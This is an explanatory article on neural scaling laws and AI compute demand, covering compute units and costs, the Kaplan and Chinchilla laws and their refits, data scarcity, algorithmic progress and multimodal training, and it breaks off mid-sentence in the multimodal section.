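# Scaling laws and the demand for computing power, including multimodal models and defence spending

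## What computing demand means and how it is measured

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that a computer adjusts until it predicts data well. Making and running such a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which engineers call compute. They use the same word for the chips that perform it. A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to past training results to predict how a model's error falls as its makers use more compute, add data or enlarge the model. Forecasters combine these equations with evidence on usage, prices and investment to estimate how many chips the world will want by about 2030 and in the decade after. Most buyers are private companies, though defence ministries now buy AI systems too.

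A model has N parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It is trained on D tokens, each a piece of a word or a patch of an image. During training, the model predicts a token, and the software compares the prediction with the true token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The loss is the average size of that error. Every token is processed using the parameters, so the amount of arithmetic grows with both N and D. In "sparse" models, only some parameters act on a given token, and only those count toward the arithmetic. Arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second.

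### Experiments, final runs and inference

Before developers build a model for release, they train small models to compare methods, generate artificial training data, and train some models that they never release. The final training run produces the model they release. After release, the model is run to produce outputs, which is called inference. The final training run happens once, but the total compute used for inference grows with every question a user asks.

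Developers run experiments first because a large training run is expensive and they want to know that the algorithm is right before committing to it. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, made this point on a podcast that Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites.

Final training runs get most of the public attention but account for a small part of spending on research and development (R&D) compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with 9.6% of it going to final runs of released models. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimated the cost of training each company's released models and divided it by the R&D compute spending disclosed in its Hong Kong stock-market filings. The share was 22.6%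 at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Excluding one video model lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%.

These shares come from only three companies, and they measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Even so, a forecaster who counts only the cost of the final run will miss most of a developer's R&D spending and all of its spending on serving users. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference, which serves users. If final runs still made up a tenth of the R&D half, which outsiders cannot check, they used about a twentieth of the total.

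### One quantity in four units

Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would have the same peak performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. On that scale, one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips equals 2.53 H100s, and Amazon's Trainium2 equals about 0.66. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* counts the roughly 800,000 Google TPU chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 as 2 million H100-equivalents.

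No real workload reaches the peak. Chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and the share of peak performance that a workload does achieve is its utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training. (They set that range for the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower memory and connections.) They assume less for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating text. Their formula for the cost of a run is:

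cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

As an example, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about five times the estimated computation for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. This example assumes that the developer uses H100s at 25% utilisation and 16-bit numbers, for which each chip's peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second.

| Unit | The same run | What the conversion assumes |
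|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10²⁶ FLOP | |
| Chip time | about 112 million H100-hours | 989 trillion FLOP/s at 25% utilisation |
| Chips | 100,000 H100s for 47 days | the developer chooses the number of chips |
| Power | about 145 megawatts | 1,453 watts per chip, with its share of the server and other IT equipment |
| Dollars | about $225 million | rental at $2 per chip-hour |

The dollar figure is uncertain because it depends on the assumed utilisation and rent. With 35% utilisation and a rent of $1.50 an hour, both inside Denain and Wu's ranges, the run costs about $120 million. With 15% utilisation and a rent of $3.00 an hour, it costs $560 million.

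It is also a rental figure, which differs from the cost of owning the machines. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s at a capital cost of $35 billion. That comes to $50,000 per H100-equivalent, or $5 billion for a site that could host the run in the table. The capital cost includes the chips and, as Epoch AI notes, substantial spending on servers, networks and buildings. Forecasters who use dollars have to specify whether they mean a year's rent or the capital cost, because the two differ by a large multiple.

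A figure in megawatts may cover only IT power, which is what the computing hardware draws, or may also include cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that total power is about 1.2 times IT power at the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so computing capacity grows faster than power capacity. OpenAI disclosed that its power capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a factor of 9.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, grew about 17 times over the same period.

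Analysts can check such a conversion for OpenAI by comparing estimates based on its power with estimates based on its reported cloud bill, which was $16.3 billion for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year based on power, and 1.64 million based on spending. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 based on power and 506,000 based on spending. The method therefore seems accurate to within about a third for OpenAI, which has disclosed an unusual amount of information.

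H100-equivalents count only peak arithmetic, but inference speed also depends on memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year by an index that includes these factors, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Forecasts that rely only on H100-equivalents will therefore understate how much inference capacity the new chips add.

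### Demand, orders, supply and feasibility

In economics, demand is the amount that buyers would purchase at each price. Forecasts of "compute demand" often leave out the price, which makes them hard to interpret. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of compute is plummeting but usage is growing faster, so total spending is rising. Axios concludes that even record investment is not buying enough compute to meet full demand. That may well be right at current prices, but the shortfall would shrink if prices rose and grow if they fell.

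Orders are a narrower measure of demand, because they bind someone to pay. In April 2026 Google reported a cloud backlog (contracted work not yet booked as revenue) of over $460 billion, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). Plans are weaker evidence than contracts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest AI developers are planning infrastructure worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits and perhaps beyond what they can raise alone. A chipmaker cannot count on such a plan until a lender or a cloud company agrees to cover the cost.

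Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier. These are Nvidia's promises to buy from its suppliers, and multiyear contracts for memory account for most of the latest rise. They reflect what Nvidia expects to sell rather than what customers have ordered.

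Supply is what the factories can deliver in a given period. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes demand as still exceeding supply in November 2026. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory and an advanced form of packaging that joins memory to processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's output of both in 2025. A chip typically starts work between about six weeks and six months after Nvidia books the sale.

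Technical feasibility, the loosest of these ideas, covers whatever engineers could build or run if somebody chose to pay for it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. On the same assumptions as in the table, a site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents could do it in about six weeks, and at least one site of roughly that size probably exists. It is unclear whether a developer would rather use those six weeks to train one model than to run experiments and serve paying users. Scaling laws cannot settle this because they relate compute to loss and do not measure what a lower loss is worth to a buyer.

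### The scale in late 2026

The largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Epoch AI, working from outside the company, estimated that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The run was already the largest known in September 2025, when RAND opened its question, and Epoch AI still listed it as such in the second half of 2026.

The record has probably stood for so long in such a fast-moving field because developers often keep the compute behind their leading models secret. Analysts can calculate the figure if a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, or the hardware used and the length of training. Otherwise they infer it from test scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which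 do extra computation before they answer. The true record may therefore be well above 5 × 10²⁶.

Which AI data centre is the largest depends on the unit. New Carlisle had the most IT power in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee at about 946, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 leads in computing capacity. Epoch AI projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents there for July, compared with about 820,000 at New Carlisle in June. Amazon filled New Carlisle with its own Trainium2 chips, which deliver about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200. All of these figures are outside estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time, so the 10% gap between the two sites is too small to show which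 has more power.

Spending on computing is better documented. Nvidia disclosed data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

Each company discloses its own capital expenditure, the spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, mostly as guidance for the year. Love and Soper (2026), in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*, give a combined 2026 total of about $750 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Of that, Amazon plans to spend roughly $220 billion and Alphabet as much as $205 billion. Meta's April guidance was up to $145 billion. Press figures for Microsoft differ, with $190 billion in Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) and $175 billion in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).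 Microsoft's financial year ends in June, which may explain some of the difference. Both figures are consistent with a total near $750 billion.

These sums should not be added together, because the same chip can be counted in all three. Hyperscale customers, the companies that run the largest clouds, accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and they pay for the chips out of capital expenditure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, by Epoch AI's estimate, much of it to rent machines that Amazon and Google had already bought. Some capital expenditure also goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems rather than to chips, as Axios points out.

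OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier developers together, including Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. A forecast based only on these developers would therefore probably leave out at least half of the compute in use.

To estimate how many chips a scaling law implies, a forecaster first uses the law to find the compute that one training run needs to reach a chosen loss. Images, audio and video change that amount, and reinforcement learning adds to it. Experiments and inference then multiply the total several times over. Dividing the total FLOP by peak speed and utilisation gives the number of chips, which the forecaster uses to calculate power in megawatts and cost in dollars. Developers' orders then depend on whether they can finance the bill and whether suppliers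 can deliver. Defence budgets enter at this last step and raise the total only where they pay for chips that private buyers would not have bought anyway.

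## From a scaling law to the compute a training run needs

To convert a target loss into FLOP, forecasters usually start from an equation that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in 2022. Researchers at OpenAI had published a similar law in 2020 but recommended very different model sizes, and developers had followed that recommendation.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Model sizes ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They also varied the models' shape, from deep and narrow to shallow and wide, but this changed the loss by only a few percent when the number of parameters was fixed.

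Each doubling of the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, as long as data was plentiful. Each doubling of compute, used as efficiently as possible, cut it by about 3.4%. These relationships are power laws, meaning that multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by another fixed factor. The power law for compute held as compute varied by a factor of about 100 million.

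Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how much arithmetic training takes. A model uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. Total training compute C is therefore approximately:

C = 6ND

The rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in its context. This computation was a small share of the total for models with a context of 1,024 tokens, but it grows with the length of the context.

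In the OpenAI law, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 5.5 times larger and is trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers did build large models on little data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

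Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one method, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each to find the size with the lowest loss. They also read the best sizes off the training curves, and fitted an equation to all the final losses. In all three methods, the best model size and number of training tokens grew at nearly the same rate, roughly as the square root of compute (C^0.5).

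They tested the result by training a new model, Chinchilla, with Gopher's compute budget. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, over four times as many. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's learning-rate schedule explained much of the disagreement. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's group used one long schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the rate came down.

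Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this with over 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's setup, got an exponent for model size of about 0.85, and then corrected one difference at a time. Counting the arithmetic in the model's last layer, which Kaplan had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, the phase at the start when the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run lowered it only slightly, to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and learning rate for each model size brought it to about 0.5, even when the learning rate was not reduced during training, so the original explanation, that the schedule caused the discrepancy, was wrong.

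*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) explains most of the difference between the two laws with algebra. Kaplan's parameter counts excluded the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers, which makes up a large share of a tiny model's parameters but a negligible share of a big one's. Pearce and Song recomputed Chinchilla's law with Kaplan's way of counting at Kaplan's model sizes and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

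Under both explanations, the errors were worst in the smallest models. These errors changed the slope of the fitted line, which developers then extended to models over a hundred times larger than any in the experiments.

### The best split of a compute budget

The equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain for a perfect model with unlimited data because nobody can predict text with certainty. The term A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to its limited training data. Together they make up the reducible loss. Researchers estimate the five constants E, A, B, α and β from training runs.

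For a fixed budget C, choosing N also settles D, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the equation gives:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the size term and enlarges the data term. The lowest loss is where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, one percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one percent more tokens. Solving for N and D gives the compute-optimal split:

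N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same at every scale. In Hoffmann's experiments, that ratio was about 20.

With D = 20N, the compute is 6 × N × 20N = 120N². For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold in RAND's forecasting question, N is the square root of 10²⁷/120, or about 2.9 trillion parameters, and D is about 58 trillion tokens.

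The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up under extensive checking. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts differed by up to 15% from those implied by its descriptions of the models. They refitted the law with three versions of the counts and got about 20 each time. They also deliberately distorted the counts. When they added a constant to every count, much as Kaplan's treatment of embeddings had subtracted one, the ratio changed with scale. A uniform percentage error changed the ratio by the same factor at every scale.

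Errors in the split between model size and training tokens waste little compute. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the fixed-budget method, which Meta used to plan its Llama 3 405B model, and found that it overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60% compared with fitting the whole equation. At the scale of that model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this error would waste only 6.5% of the compute. The loss is almost flat near the optimum, so a forecaster who gets the split wrong can still get the compute about right.

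### The cost of a lower loss

When a developer always uses the best split, the size term and the data term shrink at the same rate as compute grows:

L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 2^(1/γ) times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give γ ≈ 0.154 and a factor of about 91.

Those exponents turned out to be faulty. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from a chart in the Chinchilla paper by reading each dot's position and colour from the image file. The published constants fitted these results badly, partly because they had been rounded (β was 0.2849 before rounding). The DeepMind researchers later confirmed that the fitting software had also stopped before it reached the best fit.

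The refit gives α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, so γ ≈ 0.178 and the factor is about 49. Each exponent has a standard error of about 0.02. If both are off by that much in the same direction, the factor could be as low as 40 or as high as 62.

The two versions compare as follows, using the unrounded published constants:

| | Published constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
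| Reducible loss removed by 10 times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |
| Best model size at 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.2 trillion parameters | 3.3 trillion parameters |
| Best dataset at 10²⁷ FLOP | 137 trillion tokens | 50 trillion tokens |

The two fits predict nearly the same improvement from the next tenfold increase in compute. Their estimates of the compute needed to reach a distant target differ much more, because the difference between the exponents compounds. Suppose a developer starts from a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated size of the largest known run, and wants to halve the reducible loss. This takes 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the refit and 4.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the published constants. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 25% utilisation, the two runs would cost about $55 billion and $99 billion. A second halving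 would widen the gap from a factor of 1.8 to more than 3.

Forecasts that aim at an absolute loss are more fragile still. With the published constants, a loss of 1.80 takes about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which developers have already exceeded. With the refit, 1.80 is below the irreducible loss and no amount of compute would reach it. (The refit's E has a standard error of 0.03, so even this is not certain.)

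Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found that the Chinchilla episode reflects a more general problem than one team's software error. They took four published sets of training runs, including Llama 3's, and fitted the equation in the standard way. Then they searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. At that scale, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

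The standard method's error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum, so some of this spread comes from poor fitting. Better software would remove that part, but some spread would remain, because on artificial data two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

Forecasts to 2030 extrapolate by much more than 300 times. The fixed-budget experiments behind Chinchilla stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 10²⁷ is over 300,000 times that. The Chinchilla model was a successful test at about 190 times the largest of those experiments, but DeepMind had only two comparable runs of that size. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs of curvature in their data, which a simple power law ignores. Developers can refit the law each time they finish a larger run. Outside forecasters usually lack those results, and for a distant loss target they should probably give a range of compute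 spanning at least a factor of ten.

Researchers also dispute the form of the equation. According to *Skaling* (2026), adding separate terms for model size (N) and data (D) ignores how the two interact, which produces errors at the edges of the tested range. The paper proposes one extra exponent that links N and D. With it, researchers could match the accuracy of the usual fit using as little as a tenth of the compute on experiments.

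*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) recommends dropping the formula and predicting loss from N and D with a neural network. The network may well describe the tested range better, but it gives forecasters little reason to trust its predictions far outside that range. The same paper warns that leaving out E, as some earlier work did, makes the exponents come out far too low. Kaplan's compute law had no E. Under that law, halving the entire loss takes about a million times the compute, and the loss would approach zero as compute grew, which Kaplan and colleagues knew could not continue.

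### Why developers depart from the optimum

The compute-optimal split minimises training compute but leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a smaller model saves compute for as long as people use it. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added inference compute to the scaling law and concluded that a developer who expects about a billion requests should train a smaller model on more data than Chinchilla's split suggests.

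Under the refitted constants, a model half the optimal size can reach the same loss if it trains on about 2.5 times as many tokens. Training it takes 26% more compute, but processing each token for users takes half as much. The smaller model uses less compute in total once it has processed about 1.6 times as many tokens for users as the larger model would have trained on.

A model a quarter of the optimal size takes about 4.5 times the compute to train to the same quality, and a model below about 15% of the optimal size can't reach that quality with any amount of data. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, some on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and quality kept improving. But scaling laws fitted only to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated how much the extra tokens helped at the extremes, so the actual compute needed may be higher.

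*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this over-training as a deliberate choice. According to Czech and colleagues, it is typical of small and medium models, while developers still often train the largest model in a family near the optimum. Llama 3 405B's training compute implies about 39 tokens per parameter, not far above 20. Forecasters can therefore use the compute-optimal law for the largest runs, but it will understate the compute developers use to train the smaller models that many users get.

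The equation also assumes that every token is new. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, added a term for the declining value of repeated tokens. Repeated text works almost as well as fresh text for up to about four passes through the data, and after that the benefit fades. Every pass takes the same 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a developer who runs short of text needs more compute to reach a given loss. Mixing in computer code roughly doubled the data available for training.

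For sparse models, the N in C = 6ND includes only the parameters used on each token. If a model has 2 trillion parameters and uses 100 billion of them on each token, entering the total will overestimate its training compute by a factor of 20.

The loss also depends on the inactive parameters, which the two-variable equation cannot represent. It is unclear how much compute sparsity saves at the largest scales. Hoffmann and colleagues cited early evidence that the advantage of sparsity shrinks as models grow, but noted that those experiments used a fixed number of tokens and may have underestimated the advantage.

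### When text runs short

A model ten times larger needs about ten times as much text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable public stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes poor-quality text and already allows for several passes through the rest, so multiplying it again for repetition would count repetition twice. Based on the trends of the time, the researchers expected developers to be training on datasets as large as the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

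The compute at which this happens depends on r, the number of tokens per parameter. Since N = D/r, the rule C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/r. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 54 times the largest known run. The ends of the interval give 3 × 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

A developer who trains on 100 tokens per parameter would use up the 300 trillion tokens at 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Compute-optimal runs would use them up at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP with Chinchilla's published constants, and at about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the refit.

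A developer that ran out of new text could still build larger models but would gain less from them. With the refit, the data term makes up about 49% of the reducible loss in a compute-optimal run. If the amount of training data, D, can no longer grow, even an infinitely large model would remove only the other 51%. The developer would therefore have much less reason to spend more on pre-training with text.

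*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that data is already a more fundamental constraint than compute, because the amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. That difference is a good reason to expect a shortage. But the paper goes too far in treating compute as "effectively unbounded", since demand for AI chips exceeded supply in late 2026. Its argument is more persuasive for particular kinds of text, such as good code, mathematics, medical writing and languages other than English, which could run short much sooner than the total amount of text suggests.

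Several things could postpone the limit. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that better data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Developers can also train on text written by models, or add images, audio and video, which follow their own scaling laws.

### Algorithmic progress

Better training methods reach the same loss with less compute. On a chart of loss against compute, they shift the whole curve to the left. Researchers measure the shift as a multiplier, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new method needs.

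The move from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's is an example. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for one the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The refitted constants give a similar estimate for Gopher, that DeepMind could have reached the same loss with about half the compute.

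Ho and colleagues also estimated that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 64 over four years, which is enough to halve the reducible loss with no additional compute if the refit is right. However, the interval gives factors from 11 to nearly 800 over the same four years, a wider range than the dispute over Chinchilla's exponents produces.

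*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) challenges the idea of a steady yearly rate. Earlier work estimated that efficiency rose by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed important innovations one at a time from small models and could account for a factor of less than 10. Including other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than 100. Most of the remaining gain came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers. The gain from Chinchilla's split also grows with scale, as the factors of 1.75 and 4 illustrate.

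Compute and algorithmic progress may therefore not be independent. If much of the measured progress came from running better methods at larger scale, a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. A forecaster who extends both trends separately would then count some of the same improvement twice. The evidence for this dependence is fairly good for the transformer but much thinner for methods introduced since 2023, many of which developers keep secret.

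Greater efficiency does not necessarily reduce demand for chips. It lowers the compute needed to reach a given loss, but developers have aimed for a lower loss. Although methods had improved since GPT-4 was trained in 2023 or earlier, Grok 4's training run in 2025 used about 25 times GPT-4's estimated compute.

### What a lower loss is worth

A scaling law estimates how much compute a lower loss requires, but not how useful that lower loss will be, and the two are only loosely related even on tests. With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is only about 1.3% below Gopher's, yet its MMLU score was 7.6 percentage points higher. Its score also beat the 63.4% that expert forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023, over a year later. The gains varied by subject, with Chinchilla doing better than Gopher in 51 of the 57, equally well in two and worse in four.

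Small changes in loss can bring large changes in what a model can do, and the equation does not predict which abilities will improve or by how much. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP uses roughly 1,700 times Chinchilla's compute budget, and its predicted loss is about 6% lower than that of a compute-optimal run on that budget. A customer might find the resulting model transformative or barely notice the difference on the tasks they care about.

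Since the law cannot show whether a developer would pay for such a run, many forecasters of training compute start by projecting how much developers will be able to spend. They convert that amount into FLOP, and only then use the scaling law to estimate the model's loss.

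## How images, audio and video change training compute

Developers train many current models on images, audio and video as well as text. A transformer processes all of these as tokens, so training still takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Images, audio and video give developers more tokens to train on, but each of those tokens may improve the model less than a text token would. Forecasters therefore need to know how many tokens an image or an hour of video becomes, and how much those tokens lower the loss.

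### From pictures and sound to tokens

Software usually turns an image into tokens by cutting it into small squares called patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, gives 256 patches (16 by 16), each of which becomes one token. The token may be a list of numbers that comes almost directly from the pixels, or the output of a vision encoder, a separate neural network that summarises what the patch shows.

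Another method replaces each patch with the closest entry in a fixed list of visual codes, so an image becomes a string of symbols, much like text. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) used a list of 8,192 codes to turn each image into 1,024 tokens. They turned each second of speech into 50 tokens with a list of 2,000 sound codes.

The simplest way to handle video is to treat it as a series of still images. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained research models at Meta and New York University on one frame per second, with 256 tokens per frame. At those rates, an hour of video makes:

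3,600 frames × 256 tokens = 921,600 tokens

A trillion tokens would take about 1.09 million hours of video, or 124 years of continuous footage. Other choices give very different totals:

| Data | Tokens per second | Tokens per hour | Hours for a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 50 | 180,000 | 5.6 million |
| Video, 1 frame per second, 256 tokens per frame | 256 | 921,600 | 1.09 million |
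| Video, 1 frame per second, 1,024 tokens per frame | 1,024 | 3.7 million | 271,000 |
| Video, 24 frames per second, 256 tokens per frame | 6,144 | 22 million | 45,000 |

The compute needed to train on video depends on the frame rate. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, one hour of video takes 5.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at one frame per second and 24 times as much at 24 frames per second, even though neighbouring frames are almost identical. An estimate of video data in tokens means little without the frame rate and the number of tokens per frame.

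The rule C = 6ND also leaves out computation that matters more for video than for text. A vision encoder adds arithmetic for every image token. Video also fills a context quickly, and relating tokens to each other takes more compute per token as the context grows. Tong and colleagues trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, which hold about 15 frames, or 15 seconds of video at one frame per second. Training on an hour of video as a single sequence would require a context over 200 times longer and more compute per token.

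### Synergy and competition

Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta ran over 250 experiments with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 100 billion tokens. They used seven kinds of data: text, code, images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, and molecules written as strings of characters.

They first fitted the Chinchilla equation to each kind of data separately. With their constants, halving the reducible loss takes about 170 times the compute for speech, 1,100 times for text and over 40,000 times for images. The factor for text is far above the 49 that the refitted Chinchilla law gives, so the absolute numbers are not very reliable. Progress on images may be slow partly because fine visual texture is hard to predict, though few users need a model to predict it.

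They then trained models on two kinds of data at once, in equal shares, and fitted:

L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½[L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − S + A₁₂/N^α₁₂ + B₁₂/(D₁ + D₂)^β₁₂

The part in brackets gives the average loss of two separate models, one for each kind of data. S, the synergy, is the most that training on both kinds together can lower the loss. The last two terms represent competition, which arises because a small model has too few parameters to learn both kinds well and a short run has too little data. Competition shrinks as the model and the dataset grow. Once it falls below S, a single model does better than two separate ones.

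The scaling law fitted by Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted that competition between speech and text would disappear at about 30 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They trained a model of that size on that much data, and it clearly outperformed separate speech and text models. The largest models used to fit the law had 6.7 billion parameters, so this result tested the law beyond the sizes it was fitted to, but for only one of the seven pairs of modalities they studied.

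### Early and late fusion

Later researchers stopped using lists of visual codes and mostly studied models that take in images but produce only text. For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Shukor, Fini and colleagues at Apple and Sorbonne University trained 457 such models with 0.3 billion to 4 billion active parameters. All were native, meaning that they were trained on images and text from the start.

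In an early-fusion model, one transformer processes image patches and text together from its first layer. In a late-fusion model, a vision encoder processes the image first and passes its output to the main transformer. The training compute for late fusion is therefore:

C = 6(ND + NᵥDᵥ)

Here Nᵥ is the number of parameters in the encoder and Dᵥ is the number of image tokens.

The standard training mixture was 45% images with captions, 45% web documents that combine text and images, and 10% plain text. Shukor and colleagues averaged the loss over these three data types. For early fusion, they found α = 0.301 and β = 0.335 in the Chinchilla equation. With these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 79 times the compute, between the refitted Chinchilla factor of 49 and the original 91. The best model size grew as C^0.526 and the best number of tokens as C^0.473, where C is training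 compute.

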